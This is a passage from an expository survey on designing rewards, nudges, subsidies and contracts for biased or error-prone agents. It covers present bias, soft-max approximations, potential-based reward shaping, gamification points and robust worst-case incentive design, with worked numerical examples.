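Yu and Ho's model leaves out limited attention, which is perhaps its most awkward omission for a principal who designs websites or shops. O'Donoghue and Rabin point out that people overweight what is physically close or otherwise salient, as well as what is close in time, but a discount function depends only on delay. In the model, a coupon therefore has the same effect in small print at the bottom of a page as in a banner at the top, even though moving it may be the easiest change the principal can make.

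## How is a design computed for a biased agent?

In the three rooms, the principal can find the right bonuses by hand, starting in room 2 and working back to room 1. On a grid of 100 squares where the agent can move in four directions, she could change any of 400 rewards, and each change may affect how he values many of his other options. *Environment Design for Biased Decision Makers* gives one method for changes the principal announces in advance and another for nudges, which are much easier to compute.

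### Changing rewards in advance

With announced changes, the principal solves

$$\max_{c}\; \sum_{t}\sum_{s} p_t(s)\, r^P(s, \pi(s,t)) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{s,a} |c(s,a)| \le B, \quad \pi = h(r^A + c).$$

Here $p_t(s)$ is the probability that the agent is in state $s$ at time $t$, and $h$ is his decision rule, which maps a set of rewards to the policy he follows given his biases. For any given $c$, backward induction on his perceived Q-values yields that policy.

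Yu and Ho prove that this problem is NP-hard. Designing for a myopic agent, who considers only one step at a time, is still hard because the principal must decide which states get a share of the budget. In the earlier proof with a random first move, the agent makes a single choice and the process ends, so a myopic agent chooses as a rational one does.

To get around this, Yu and Ho replace the agent's definite choice with a soft-max choice based on his perceived Q-values. The principal's payoff then changes smoothly with $c$, and she can improve her design in small steps:

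1. Start from some set of changes, such as none at all.
2. Pick one state and one action at random.
3. Compute the agent's perceived Q-values and choice probabilities under the current rewards, then the probability of each state at each time.
4. Work out how a small change in the reward for the chosen action would shift these probabilities, and with them the principal's payoff.
5. Change that reward in proportion to the effect, and return to step 2 until the planned number of rounds is over.

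Suppose an agent with $k = 1$ and $\beta = 3$ faces the aligned rooms, with their rewards of 2, 3 and 5, and allows for errors in his later choices too. Without bonuses, he moves on from room 1 with probability 0.23 and from room 2 with probability 0.18, so he reaches room 3 about 4% of the time. A small bonus for moving on from room 1 raises the principal's payoff by about 1.0 per unit of bonus. In room 2 the increase is about 1.4 per unit, because a bonus there makes him more likely to move on from room 2 and also gives him a better reason to go there. The algorithm accounts for both effects, so it puts more into room 2 when it adjusts the reward there.

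The published steps leave out the budget, so anyone who runs the algorithm has to add a rule that keeps the total change within $B$, for example by scaling back all the changes when their total exceeds it. Like other gradient methods, the algorithm can also stop at a design that no small change improves, even if a larger change would.

How much does the soft-max agent differ from the one the principal really faces? According to Lemma 3 of the paper, the difference shrinks exponentially as $\beta$ grows:

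$$\left|Q^{\pi}(s,a,t) - Q^{\rho}(s,a,t)\right| \le O\!\left(e^{-\beta C}\right),$$

where $\pi$ is the definite policy, $\rho$ the soft-max policy and $C$ a positive constant. In the aligned rooms, for instance, moving on from room 1 is worth 5 to a rational agent who does not discount. It is worth 4.76 to a soft-max agent with $\beta = 1$, who expects to make some mistakes in room 2, and 4.995 to one with $\beta = 3$.

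However, the lemma concerns the agent's values, while the principal cares about his actions. The smallest sufficient bonus in room 2 makes the agent indifferent between leaving and moving on. A soft-max agent then moves on half the time, however large $\beta$ is, whereas a deterministic agent who breaks ties in her favour always moves on. Her payoff therefore differs between the two models even though his Q-values are nearly the same. A principal who uses the soft-max model needs some spare budget as a result. Yu and Ho report that a small $\beta$ was enough to get close to the true optimum in their simulations.

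### Pricing nudges

Yu and Ho assume that a nudge leaves the agent's perceived Q-values unchanged, so he takes the action with the highest $Q(s,a,t) + c(s,a,t)$, where $c(s,a,t)$ is the nudge on offer at time $t$. If he would otherwise take $\pi(s,t)$, the price of getting him to take $a$ is

$$c(s,a,t) = Q(s, \pi(s,t), t) - Q(s,a,t).$$

The principal can calculate every price before the agent starts, because no price depends on what else she offers. As with the myopic agent earlier, she then only has to decide which actions to buy at those prices.

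This is a linear program. Let $\phi(s,a,t)$ be the probability that the agent is in state $s$ at time $t$ and takes action $a$. Then she solves

$$\max_{\phi \ge 0}\; \sum_{s,a,t} r^P(s,a)\, \phi(s,a,t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{s,a,t} c(s,a,t)\, \phi(s,a,t) \le B,$$

$$\sum_{a} \phi(s,a,0) = p_0(s), \qquad \sum_{a} \phi(s,a,t+1) = \sum_{s',a} P(s \mid s',a)\, \phi(s',a,t).$$

The last two conditions require that the agent starts where the environment puts him, and that his probability of being in a state at one step equals the probability that he moved there at the step before. Dividing $\phi(s,a,t)$ by its sum over all actions in state $s$ at step $t$ gives the probability with which he should take action $a$ there. On a grid with 400 pairs of squares and moves and 20 steps, the program has about 8,000 variables, which standard solvers can handle easily.

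This problem is easy to solve, despite being close to the NP-hard one, because the linear program allows mixtures of deterministic policies and caps the principal's expected spending instead of what she spends each time. Yu and Ho point out that nudging is also generally NP-hard when the agent has to follow a deterministic policy. The parent from earlier has 10 to spend on three chores, worth 30, 24 and 23, for which the child wants 6, 5 and 5. If each payment is all or nothing, her best choice is the last two chores, worth 47. With mixtures, she can pay for the first chore every day and the second on four days out of five, which costs 10 a day on average and is worth 49.2. But she spends 11 on most days, so the method suits a shop with thousands of customers better than a parent with a fixed sum to spend.

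With a single budget constraint, there is always an optimal solution in which the principal randomizes between two actions in at most one state at one time step, and otherwise offers a single nudge or none.

The prices make the agent exactly indifferent, and Yu and Ho assume that the principal can break such ties as she likes. As with announced bonuses, adding a tiny extra amount has almost the same effect as choosing how ties are broken. *Structural Approach to Guiding a Present-Biased Agent* (2026), which studies how to guide such an agent through the important tasks in a network, breaks ties by a fixed order of the possible steps. Under such a rule, the principal would have to check which ties are already broken in her favor.

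*On the Complexity of Sequential Incentive Design* relies on the agent's myopia to derive its fixed prices, but an appendix extends the method to an agent who plans in blocks of $N$ steps and tries to maximise his total reward in each block. The principal adds a counter to the state to track the agent's position in the current block, and can then treat him as myopic in the enlarged MDP, which has $N$ times as many states. Yu and Ho's short-sighted agent instead replans after every move, looking $\tau$ steps ahead each time.

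In the aligned rooms with $k = 1$, the nudges have to close gaps of 1/3 in room 1 and 1/2 in room 2, for a total of 5/6. Announced bonuses total 7/12, which is 1/4 less, because the agent values the announced bonus of 1/2 in room 2 at 1/4 while he is still in room 1. A nudge in room 2 has no such effect because he does not expect it.

People who meet the same nudge repeatedly will probably start to expect it. In this example, that would help the principal, because a nudge of 1/12 in room 1 would then be enough. In other environments, the agent might go out of his way to be nudged, as the child might return to the park for a better offer, and the nudge sizes the principal calculated would then be wrong.

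### Simulated agents on a grid

Yu and Ho tested both methods on the 1,000 random grids mentioned earlier. The agent starts in the middle, and each move reaches the intended square 70% of the time and a random neighbouring square otherwise. Most rewards lie between 0 and 0.5. The best region is a block of four squares whose rewards are 0.5 higher, and there are one to three lesser blocks. They set $\beta = 3$ and tested present-biased agents with $k = 1$ and $k = 10$, and short-sighted agents with $\tau = 0$, 1 and 2.

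When the agent had the same rewards as the principal, reward changes and nudges both improved her payoff, and larger budgets improved it further. Nudges needed a much smaller budget. Yu and Ho plot budgets for reward changes up to twice the best achievable payoff, but budgets for nudges only up to a fifth of it.

Much of this difference comes from how costs are counted. A change to a reward counts in full even if the agent never visits that square, whereas a nudge counts only if he gets there and accepts it. Yu and Ho acknowledge that the principal may make a change once for many agents but has to pay for nudges again with each one. If a redesign costs ten times as much as nudging one agent, it is cheaper when there are more than ten agents.

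Next, they gave a short-sighted agent with $\tau = 1$ rewards that were either unrelated to the principal's or the reverse of hers. The methods could still bring about the behaviour she wanted but generally needed larger budgets. The budgets in these tests go up to 20 times the best achievable payoff for reward changes and up to the payoff itself for nudges. If the best payoff were 12, the largest budget for reward changes would be 240, or 0.6 for each of the 400 rewards, none of which exceeds 1. A budget that large comes close to letting the principal replace the agent's rewards with her own.

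All these agents decided exactly as the principal assumed, so the simulations show that the algorithms work if her model of the agent is right. They don't measure how much the principal loses if she has the wrong $\tau$ or $k$.

### Paying the agent sooner

In the aligned rooms, the agent does best for himself by going to room 3. The principal pays him extra only because his reward of 5 arrives too late to influence him. She could instead give him part of it early. Suppose she gives him 1/3 for moving on from room 1 and 2/3 for moving on from room 2, then subtracts that total of 1 from the reward in room 3, which falls to 4. If he leaves from room 2, she subtracts the 1/3 he has already received, so he gets only 8/3 there.

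For the agent with $k = 1$, moving on from room 1 is now worth $1/3 + (2/3)/2 + 4/3 = 2$, the same as leaving. In room 2, moving on is worth $2/3 + 4/2 = 8/3$, also the same as leaving. If he breaks ties in the principal's favour, he continues to the end and collects 5 in total, so the principal has given him nothing extra. A rational agent who does not discount would be indifferent between the new arrangement and the old one.

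Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the general form of such arrangements. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and adds

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\, \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for a move from $s$ to $s'$. In the example, the potentials are 0, 1/3 and 1 for the three rooms, and 0 for the end of the task. Over a path of $H$ steps, the additions come to

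$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t \left[\gamma\, \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^H \Phi(s_H) - \Phi(s_0),$$

because each potential along the way appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the potential is 0 at the end of the task, every plan changes by the same amount, $-\Phi(s_0)$, and a rational agent ranks his plans as before. Researchers call this potential-based reward shaping. They developed it to help artificial learners find good policies sooner, and Ng and colleagues report substantial reductions in learning time.

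The cancellation works only if the agent discounts by $\gamma^t$. A present-biased agent gives an advance more weight, relative to its later repayment, than a rational agent would. The principal can therefore change the biased agent's behaviour with an advance and repayment that would make no difference to a rational agent.

Ng and colleagues also prove that any reward change that does not come from a potential, other than rescaling all rewards by a positive factor, can change which policy is best in some environment. A principal who knows the environment has more freedom. For example, the announced bonuses of 1/12 and 1/2 do not come from any potential, yet a rational agent in the aligned rooms still goes to room 3. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the 1999 result and describes all the changes that preserve the best policies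 in a given task.

### One design for every discount function

So far the principal has had to know $k$. She can do without it if she uses the value of each state to a rational agent, $V(s)$, as its potential. The expected reward for an action then becomes

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V(s')] - V(s) = Q(s,a) - V(s).$$

This is 0 for the best action, and for any other action it is minus the amount by which that action falls short of the best.

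An agent with discount function $d$ now values a plan at the sum of $d(i)\,\tilde r$ over its steps. As long as no weight is negative, no term in the sum is positive. If he follows the best policy, every term is 0. A plan that begins with an inferior action has a negative first term, which later terms cannot offset. The best policy is therefore the most attractive one to a rational, myopic, short-sighted or present-biased agent, whether or not the present-biased agent knows about his bias. His future selves also have no reason to depart from his plan.

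$V$ is 5 in each of the three aligned rooms. The new rewards are −3 for leaving room 1, −2 for leaving room 2 and 0 for reaching room 3, while the reward for moving on is still 0. The principal has lowered three rewards by 5 each, a total change of 15. She can avoid lowering the agent's total reward by adding 5 to both rewards in room 1, which doesn't affect his choice there. Leaving room 1 then gives him 2 again, and moving on gives him the whole 5 in advance. The total change is still 15.

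| Design for the aligned rooms | Works for | Total change | Extra paid to an agent who reaches room 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced bonuses of 1/12 and 1/2 | $k = 1$ | 7/12 | 7/12 |
| Nudges of 1/3 and 1/2 | $k = 1$ | 5/6 | 5/6 |
| Advances of 1/3 and 2/3 | $k = 1$ | 7/3 | 0 |
| Announced bonuses of 2 and 3 | every discount function | 5 | 5 |
| $V$ as the potential, 5 in advance | every discount function | 15 | 0 |

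Shaping appears to use a lot of the budget if the budget limits the size of the changes, as it does for Yu and Ho. If the budget limits what the principal pays out, shaping uses none of it here, but she must be able to take rewards back. A site can easily deduct points from a user who gives up halfway, but an employer may find it hard to recover an advance.

Shaping preserves the agent's best policy, so shaping alone does not help a principal who wants a different one. In the opposed rooms, where the reward in room 3 is only 1, using $V$ as the potential would make every agent leave from room 2 with a reward of 3, and the principal would get nothing. But she can first add 2 to the reward in room 3, which is just enough for a rational agent, and then shape the result. This way she pays the present-biased agent 2. With announced bonuses alone, she would pay 35/12, or about 2.9, because she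 would need the extra 11/12 to offset his bias.

However, shaping does not reduce random error. For a soft-max agent without present bias, it lowers the Q-values of all actions in a state by the same amount, $\Phi(s)$, so the differences between them don't change and the agent makes mistakes just as often.

In a task with a fixed deadline, the value of a state depends on how much time is left. The course notes *Reward Shaping* cover this case with a potential that changes from step to step. Yu and Ho's announced changes $c(s,a)$ don't vary with time, so on their grids the principal could only approximate a time-varying design.

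### Points as advances on later rewards

Lieder and Griffiths (2016), in *Helping people make better decisions using optimal gamification*, apply shaping to points and badges. Designers of apps and courses often award these by guesswork, with unpredictable results. Lieder and Griffiths propose to model the person's situation as an MDP, assign a potential to every state, and award points according to the shaping formula. Their preferred potential is $V$, which makes the points account for an action's later consequences, so the person can choose whichever action earns the most points immediately instead of planning ahead.

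One example is a game in which the player flies an aircraft between six cities, each with two possible flights. After every flight, the game ends with probability 1/6. The best route is a circuit of four cities that earns 140 on one flight and loses 30, 70 and 30 on the others, a gain of 10 per round. In Williamsville, the right flight loses 70 and the wrong one only 30, so the player has to look four flights ahead to see why the larger loss is worth taking. With optimal points added, the best flight from each city yields 2 and the alternatives yield between 0 and −76, so the player only needs to look one flight ahead.

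To compute $V$, the designer must know both the environment and what the person wants. If she doesn't, she can use a rough estimate. Lieder and Griffiths suggest one that falls steadily with the distance from the goal:

$$\hat V(s) = \hat V(\text{goal}) \left(1 - \frac{\text{distance from } s \text{ to the goal}}{\text{largest distance from any state to the goal}}\right).$$

In the flight game, the goal is Smithsville, where the flight worth 140 starts. With these approximate points, a person needs to look only two or three flights ahead instead of four. Because the points still follow the shaping formula, a bad estimate cannot mislead a person who plans perfectly, though it can mislead one who doesn't.

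A more obvious scheme would award 50 points for every flight that brings the aircraft closer to Smithsville, but this makes a worse route look better. Without the bonus, the loop from Jonesville to Clarksville to Smithsville and back earns nothing over its three flights. It collects the bonus twice, which raises its average to about 33 points per flight. The best circuit also collects the bonus twice but takes four flights, so it averages only 27.5. Unlike a potential, the scheme never takes points away when the aircraft flies off again, so it rewards the player for going round in circles. Klassen (2016), in slides on the shaping theorem, describes the same failure in a simulated bicycle that circles instead of heading for its goal.

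Lieder and Griffiths note that a designer may also add the same constant to all the points, for example to keep the average reward unchanged. This is safe in the flight game because the player cannot influence how long the game lasts, but it is unsafe in the three rooms, where the agent can leave early. In the opposed version, using $V$ as the potential sets the rewards in room 2 to 0 for leaving and −2 for moving on, and the reward in room 3 to 0. If the designer then adds 3 to every reward to remove the negative numbers, leaving room 2 earns 3, while moving on earns 1 and then another 3 in room 3. A rational agent that used to leave now moves on, for a total of 4. An app that gives a few points for every action to encourage its users may make the same mistake.

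### Rewards for artificial planners

Computer scientists face a similar problem when they build a program that can search only a few steps ahead. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) argue that a limited program often does better by its designer's standards if its reward differs from the designer's own goals. Unlike a principal, the designer can choose any reward without paying for it.

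In an experiment by Sorg and colleagues, a simulated bird looks for worms in three dead-end corridors on a grid of nine squares. Whenever it eats a worm, another appears at the end of a different corridor, up to eight steps away. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible. A bird that plans fewer than eight steps ahead sometimes sees no worm within that range, and then wanders at random. Sorg and colleagues added a second reward for actions the bird had not taken recently in its current position, and used simulation to search for the best weights on the two rewards. The extra reward makes the bird explore systematically until a worm comes within range.

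The best reward did at least as well as the designer's own reward at every planning depth. It helped most at intermediate depths, where it sometimes improved performance as much as planning two or more extra steps would have. It made no difference to a bird that planned eight or more steps ahead, which already behaved optimally, or to one that did not plan, which moved at random whatever the rewards. Changing a biased agent's rewards has the same limits, because rewards can affect its behavior only through the planning it does.

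In another experiment, the bird could plan any number of steps ahead but could see a worm only when it was on the same square. With the designer's reward, it ate less than one worm per 100,000 steps, while a bird that moved at random ate about 6 per 1,000 steps. With the best combined reward, which gave nearly seven times as much weight to novelty as to eating, it ate about 75 per 1,000 steps, compared with 115 for a program that kept track of where the worm could still be.

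Shaping could not have produced that reward. *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2011) shows that shaping is equivalent to a technique used in chess programs, which estimate the value of the position where their search stops. If the planner stops after $H$ steps, the intermediate potentials in the sum above cancel and leave $\gamma^H \Phi(s_H)$, an estimate of the value beyond its horizon. With $V$ as the potential, this estimate is exact, so a planner whose only fault is a short horizon chooses optimally, and no other reward can improve on that.

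Most practical planners have other faults because they examine only a sample of possible futures. Their estimates are noisy, and taking the highest of several noisy estimates tends to overstate the value of the best action. Some planners also include the results of poor actions tried early in the search in their averages. These errors arise all along the path, but shaping can correct a plan's value only according to where the plan ends. If two paths of equal length have the same start, end and total original reward, no potential can make the planner prefer one of them, but a general reward can. In experiments by Sorg and colleagues, well-chosen general rewards worked better for these planners than any end-of-search estimate tested.

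*Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) also uses a soft-max choice and follows the gradient of the designer's payoff to find such rewards. It adjusts the rewards while the program is running, so the designer learns from the program's behavior instead of having to simulate it beforehand. As with Yu and Ho's algorithm, the search generally ends at a local optimum.

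## What can be guaranteed when only the size of the agent's errors is known?

The designs in the last section depend on knowing how the agent decides. In the aligned rooms, a principal who takes $k$ to be 1 when it is 2 offers too little, and the agent leaves room 1 at once. Often she knows even less, perhaps only that he rarely does much worse than he could, and not whether he is impatient, careless or badly informed. She can then pick a number ε, assume that he loses at most ε compared with his best policy, and prepare for the response within that limit that is worst for her.

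If she pays bonuses only when the agent collects them and has no fixed budget, her problem is

$$\max_{c \ge 0}\; \min_{\pi \in \Pi_\varepsilon(c)} \left[V(\pi, r^P) - V(\pi, c)\right], \qquad \Pi_\varepsilon(c) = \left\{\pi : V(\pi, r^A + c) \ge \max_{\pi'} V(\pi', r^A + c) - \varepsilon\right\}.$$

The set $\Pi_\varepsilon(c)$ contains every policy whose value to the agent, with the bonuses $c$ in place, is within ε of the best achievable. When ε = 0, the problem is the same as the earlier one with ties broken against the designer.

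In the aligned rooms, leaving room 1 gives the agent a reward of 2, leaving room 2 gives 3, and room 3 gives 5. If ε is 2.5, he won't leave room 1, because he would lose 3. But he may leave room 2, where he would lose only 2, and the principal may then get nothing. If she adds slightly more than 0.5 to the reward in room 3, leaving room 2 loses him more than 2.5, so he must go on to room 3, whatever the cause of his errors.

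Bacchiocchi, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Contract Design Under Approximate Best Responses*, note that an agent's response may be slightly suboptimal because the principal is wrong about him, because he cannot compute his best action, or because he misreads her offer. He may also still be learning how to respond. Lin and Chen (2024), in *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*, study an agent who learns over many rounds how to respond to a principal who cannot commit in advance, and they reduce that problem to a single round in which he responds approximately optimally.

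### Joint welfare

Hu and Tao (2026), in *Optimal Robust Subsidy Policies for Irrational Agent in Principal-Agent MDPs*, apply the worst-case approach to MDPs. They first show that when the agent is rational, the principal's best subsidy leads to the policy that maximizes social welfare, the sum of the two parties' utilities.

A payment from the principal to the agent doesn't change the sum of their payoffs, as *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) also notes for a principal and an agent in an MDP. Bonuses cannot leave a rational agent with less than he could get without them, and the cheapest bonuses leave him with exactly that. The principal keeps the rest, so she wants the total to be as large as possible. In the opposed rooms, where room 3 pays the agent 1 and the principal 10, going there produces 11 in total and leaving room 2 produces 3. The agent can get 3 by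 himself, so she pays him 2 and keeps 8. If room 3 were worth only 1.5 to her, the total there would be 2.5, and she would do better to leave the rooms unchanged.

The principal can easily find the policy with the highest welfare by adding the two reward functions together and solving an ordinary MDP. This seems to answer a question that Zhang and Parkes left open, which is how hard the principal's problem is when she counts payments as a cost but has no cap on them, at least when bonuses are attached to actions and both parties discount alike. With a cap, she may be unable to afford that policy, and she faces the knapsack problem again.

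The smallest bonuses are also the most fragile, since they only make the agent indifferent. To guarantee herself anything in the opposed rooms, the designer has to offer more than 2 in bonuses.

### Occasional errors

How much more depends on whether the agent can mix policies. So far he has followed a single policy, but a person who makes the same trip every day may make mistakes only on some days. If ε limits his average loss, he can make a large mistake as long as it is rare.

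In the aligned example with a bonus of $c$ in room 3, the agent loses $2 + c$ by leaving room 2. If he leaves with probability $q$, his average loss is $q(2 + c)$, so with ε = 2.5 he can choose any $q$ up to $2.5/(2 + c)$. A bonus slightly over 0.5 therefore rules out leaving every time, but he can still leave almost every time.

| Bonus in room 3 | Her guaranteed payoff if he follows one definite policy | How often he may leave room 2 if he can mix | Her guaranteed payoff if he can mix |
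|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | always | 0 |
| just over 0.5 | 9.5 | almost always | almost 0 |
| 2 | 8 | 63% | 3.0 |
| 3.5 | 6.5 | 45% | 3.5 |
| 6 | 4 | 31% | 2.75 |

The payoffs are net of the bonus. Writing $x$ for $2 + c$, the amount he loses by leaving room 2, her guaranteed payoff in the last column is

$$\left(1 - \frac{2.5}{x}\right)(12 - x) = 14.5 - x - \frac{30}{x}.$$

This function is concave, with a single peak at $x = \sqrt{30}$, where the bonus is about 3.48 and the payoff is about 3.55. A larger bonus would make the agent more reliable, but she would pay it every time he succeeds.

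Hu and Tao prove that the general problem of finding the best robust subsidies reduces to maximising a concave function of one variable. Their agent accepts any policy whose expected total utility is within ε of his personal optimum. Even if the principal can change hundreds of rewards, she has to search over only one number, and she avoids the poor local optima that trap the gradient methods. The earlier problems with a fixed budget were NP-hard even for a perfectly rational agent, so removing the budget cap seems to simplify the problem more than the agent's unreliability complicates it.

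They also find that the best subsidies concentrate along the trajectories that maximise social welfare. In the rooms example, a bonus for moving on from room 1 would be wasted, because the agent keeps it even if he then goes astray in room 2. A bonus in room 3 would discourage him from going astray, because he would forfeit it.

Hu and Tao also bound the resulting loss of welfare. In the example, each time the agent fails to reach room 3, joint welfare falls by 12, since the two parties get 15 there and only 3 if he leaves room 2. With the best bonus he fails at most 46% of the time, so the average loss is at most about 5.5. Even in this worst case the agent averages about 6, more than the 5 he could have had without any bonus.

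### Limits on the error in each state

A limit on the average loss gives little protection in rare situations. Suppose a hospital wants its nurses to follow a tedious procedure in an emergency that occurs on one shift in a hundred. If ε is 0.5 per shift, a nurse may always skip the procedure, even if she loses 50 each time, because her average loss is only 0.5. To rule this out, the hospital would have to make the penalty or bonus even larger, although a nurse who is careful in ordinary work may be just as careful in an emergency.

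One could instead limit the agent's error in every state, but this limit needs a more exact definition, because plausible definitions disagree even in the three rooms. In the aligned version without bonuses, with ε = 2.5, the agent may leave room 2, since this loses him 2. Whether he may leave room 1 depends on what we assume he would do in room 2. If he would make no further mistakes, staying in room 1 is worth 5 and leaving loses him 3, which is more than ε. If he would leave room 2 anyway, staying in room 1 is worth only 3 and leaving loses him 1, which is less than ε. Under this second definition, two permitted errors combine into a total loss of 3. Over a long task, such errors can add up to many times ε.

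Hu and Tao analyse two natural definitions and find that both make the problem intractable. Under one, the agent's policy is no longer Markovian, so his action in a state can depend on how he reached it. Under the other, finding the best subsidy scheme is NP-hard.

The agent's worst-case behavior in a given place might depend on how he got there. Suppose that two corridors lead to the same room, and that from any point onwards the agent may waste at most 2.5. He can waste 1 in the first corridor and 2 in the room, but the waste in the corridor hurts the principal more. In her worst case, an agent who takes the first corridor wastes 1 there and then nothing in the room, because a total of 3 would exceed the limit. An agent who takes the second corridor has wasted nothing when he arrives, so he can waste 2 in the room. No rule that assigns one action to each place describes this behavior, so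 the principal would have to keep track of how much the agent has already wasted.

### Leaving a margin

*Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* treats the agent's errors together with ties broken against the designer and small misjudgements of the agent's rewards, because any of the three can undermine a design at a point where a slight change makes the agent switch policies.

The paper looks for an interior-point design, one that still produces the intended behavior if every bonus changes a little. In the opposed rooms, a bonus of 2 leaves the agent indifferent, while a bonus of 2.5 breaks the tie by a margin of 0.5. With this margin, the principal still gets the intended behavior if leaving room 2 is worth up to 3.5 to the agent instead of 3, or if the agent follows a deterministic policy that loses him less than 0.5. A soft-max agent still makes mistakes, but fewer. Once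 in room 2, he moves on with probability 0.82 if $\beta = 3$ and 0.993 if $\beta = 10$, compared with one half with a bonus of 2.

Adding a small margin to the best design is an old remedy for ties, but the paper points out that it can fail when the budget is fixed. For the parent with 10 to spend on three chores, the best choice is the two chores worth 47 together, but paying for them uses the whole budget and leaves nothing for a margin. If she insists on a margin, she has to settle for the chore worth 30, for which the child wants 6, leaving up to 4 for the margin. She therefore loses 17 in value, whereas without a budget she would lose almost nothing. Because she also has to change which chores she pays for, she can't just compute the ordinary optimum and adjust it afterwards.

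### Contracts and Stackelberg games

Bacchiocchi and colleagues apply the worst-case approach to a single decision made under a contract. The principal sees only the outcome of the agent's action and pays him according to it. Each action has a cost to the agent, who may choose any action that is less than ε worse for him than his best one. All costs and the principal's rewards lie between 0 and 1.

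If she could earn OPT from an agent who always chooses his best action and breaks ties in her favour, then with errors she can still guarantee herself at least

$$\text{OPT} - 2\sqrt{\varepsilon} + \varepsilon.$$

In the proof, the principal starts from the contract that earns her OPT and adds a fraction $s$ of her profit under it to the agent's pay. The action that earned her OPT was already best for the agent under the old contract, so any action within $\varepsilon$ of his best under the new one gives her a profit of at least $\text{OPT} - \varepsilon/s$ before the share is paid. She keeps a fraction $1 - s$ of that profit, or at least $(1 - s)(\text{OPT} - \varepsilon/s)$. A larger share limits the loss from his errors but gives away more of her profit, and setting $s = \sqrt{\varepsilon}$ gives the bound.

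Because of the square root, even small errors can greatly reduce the guarantee. If OPT is 0.7, an ε of 0.01 lowers the guarantee to 0.51, an ε of 0.1 lowers it to about 0.17, and above roughly 0.2 the formula guarantees nothing. The bound is close to the best possible in general, since Bacchiocchi and colleagues construct problems that come arbitrarily near to it as the number of actions grows. The mixing agent in the three rooms leads to the same expression. For any ε between 1/3 and 12, the principal's best guarantee there is $(\sqrt{12} - \sqrt{\varepsilon})^2$, which becomes $1 - 2\sqrt{\varepsilon} + \varepsilon$ when payoffs are rescaled so that the 12 at stake becomes 1. An agent with many actions can presumably reduce his effort in small steps, which harms the principal as much as occasional large lapses.

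The agent can always opt out, which costs him nothing and earns the principal nothing. If her contract guarantees her any profit, opting out must be worse for him than his best action by at least ε, so his best action gives him at least ε. She can therefore guarantee at most the highest social welfare minus ε, or zero if that is negative.

The best robust contract can be computed in polynomial time. The algorithm tries each pair of actions as the agent's best response and the permitted response that is worst for the principal. Every other action must then either leave the agent at least ε worse off than his best response or be no worse for the principal than the supposed worst response. One of these conditions is always easier to meet, and the action's social welfare determines which, so the algorithm doesn't have to try all $2^n$ combinations for $n$ actions. It checks the agent's loss for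 actions with low welfare and the principal's payoff for the rest. (The linear programs as printed reverse these conditions, but the surrounding explanation supports the order given here.) Once the actions are sorted by welfare, there are only $n + 1$ places to put the dividing line. With ten actions, the principal has to solve 1,100 linear programs, which is quick.

The problem is harder without payments. In 2023, Gan and colleagues studied robust Stackelberg equilibria in games where the leader influences the agent only through her own strategy. Bacchiocchi and colleagues report that even approximating her best robust strategy is NP-hard, though an approximation method exists whose running time grows only somewhat faster than a polynomial. Her guarantee depends on the inducibility gap $g$, which measures how easily she can get the agent to take any given action. If ε is smaller than $g$,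 she can secure at least $\text{OPT} - \varepsilon/g$. With ε = 0.01, she loses at most 0.1 if $g$ is 0.1 but up to 0.5 if $g$ is 0.02. Once ε exceeds $g$, a tiny increase in the agent's errors can cause a sudden drop in her payoff.

The result for contracts has no such gap, because the principal can always make her preferred action more attractive by sharing more of her profit. In environment design, the designer can do this only if her budget allows it. A parent with a fixed allowance for snacks is closer to the leader in a Stackelberg game, so the favourable results for contracts and subsidies may not apply to her.

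A related result for single decisions is that a contract that makes the desired action almost the agent's best can be converted into one that makes it exactly his best. *Contracting With a Reinforcement Learning Agent by Playing Trick or Treat* (2024) extends this result to an agent who acts over many steps. In that setting, the principal can also threaten to cut later payments if the agent leaves the intended path, which can earn her more than offers that depend only on the current state and time.

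### How large does ε have to be?

A guarantee for every error up to ε is useful only if the principal can name a moderate ε that bounds the agent's errors. This works quite well for small, irregular mistakes. The soft-max agent with $\beta = 1$ in the aligned rooms loses about 0.4 on average and reaches room 3 about 83% of the time. A principal who knew only the 0.4 would conclude that he reaches it at least 80% of the time. This bound is close to the actual rate, so she would rightly see little reason to seek an improvement. She can also derive a safe ε from $\beta$, since a soft-max choice among $n$ actions loses at most $\ln(n)/\beta$ on average. With $\beta = 1$ and two choices between two actions each, this gives 1.4, which is safe but more than three times the actual loss.

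A bound of ε on the agent's loss fits present bias much less well. A present-biased agent loses nothing by his own reckoning when he chooses, but he may lose a great deal in the long run, which is the loss ε measures. Kleinberg and Oren's procrastinator incurred a cost of 613 for a task he could have finished at a cost of 1, so ε would have to be 612.

The agent's loss also grows with the bonus, until the bonus is large enough to change his mind. In the aligned rooms without bonuses, an agent with $k = 2$ leaves room 1 with a reward of 2 and loses 3. A principal who observes this and sets ε to 3 will add slightly more than 1 to the reward in room 3. But the agent values a reward two steps away at only a fifth of its size, so he still leaves, and now loses 4. He changes his mind only when the reward in room 3 reaches 10, and just before that he loses almost 8. The table compares what the principal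 pays if ε has to cover the largest of these losses with what she pays if she knows $k$. It assumes the agent follows a definite policy, which is the favourable case for her.

| Agent | Loss without bonuses | Largest loss as the bonus in room 3 rises | Bonus needed if she knows only ε | Total bonuses needed if she knows $k$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k = 1$ | 3 | 4 | just over 2 | 0.58 |
| $k = 2$ | 3 | 8 | just over 6 | 1.89 |

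If he could also mix policies, an ε of 8 would leave her with a guaranteed payoff of only about 0.4 out of 10.

If she puts the bonus in room 3, no ε is large enough for a myopic agent, because each unit she adds there increases his loss by one unit. The size of his past errors doesn't help her here, but knowing that he is myopic would tell her where to put the bonuses.

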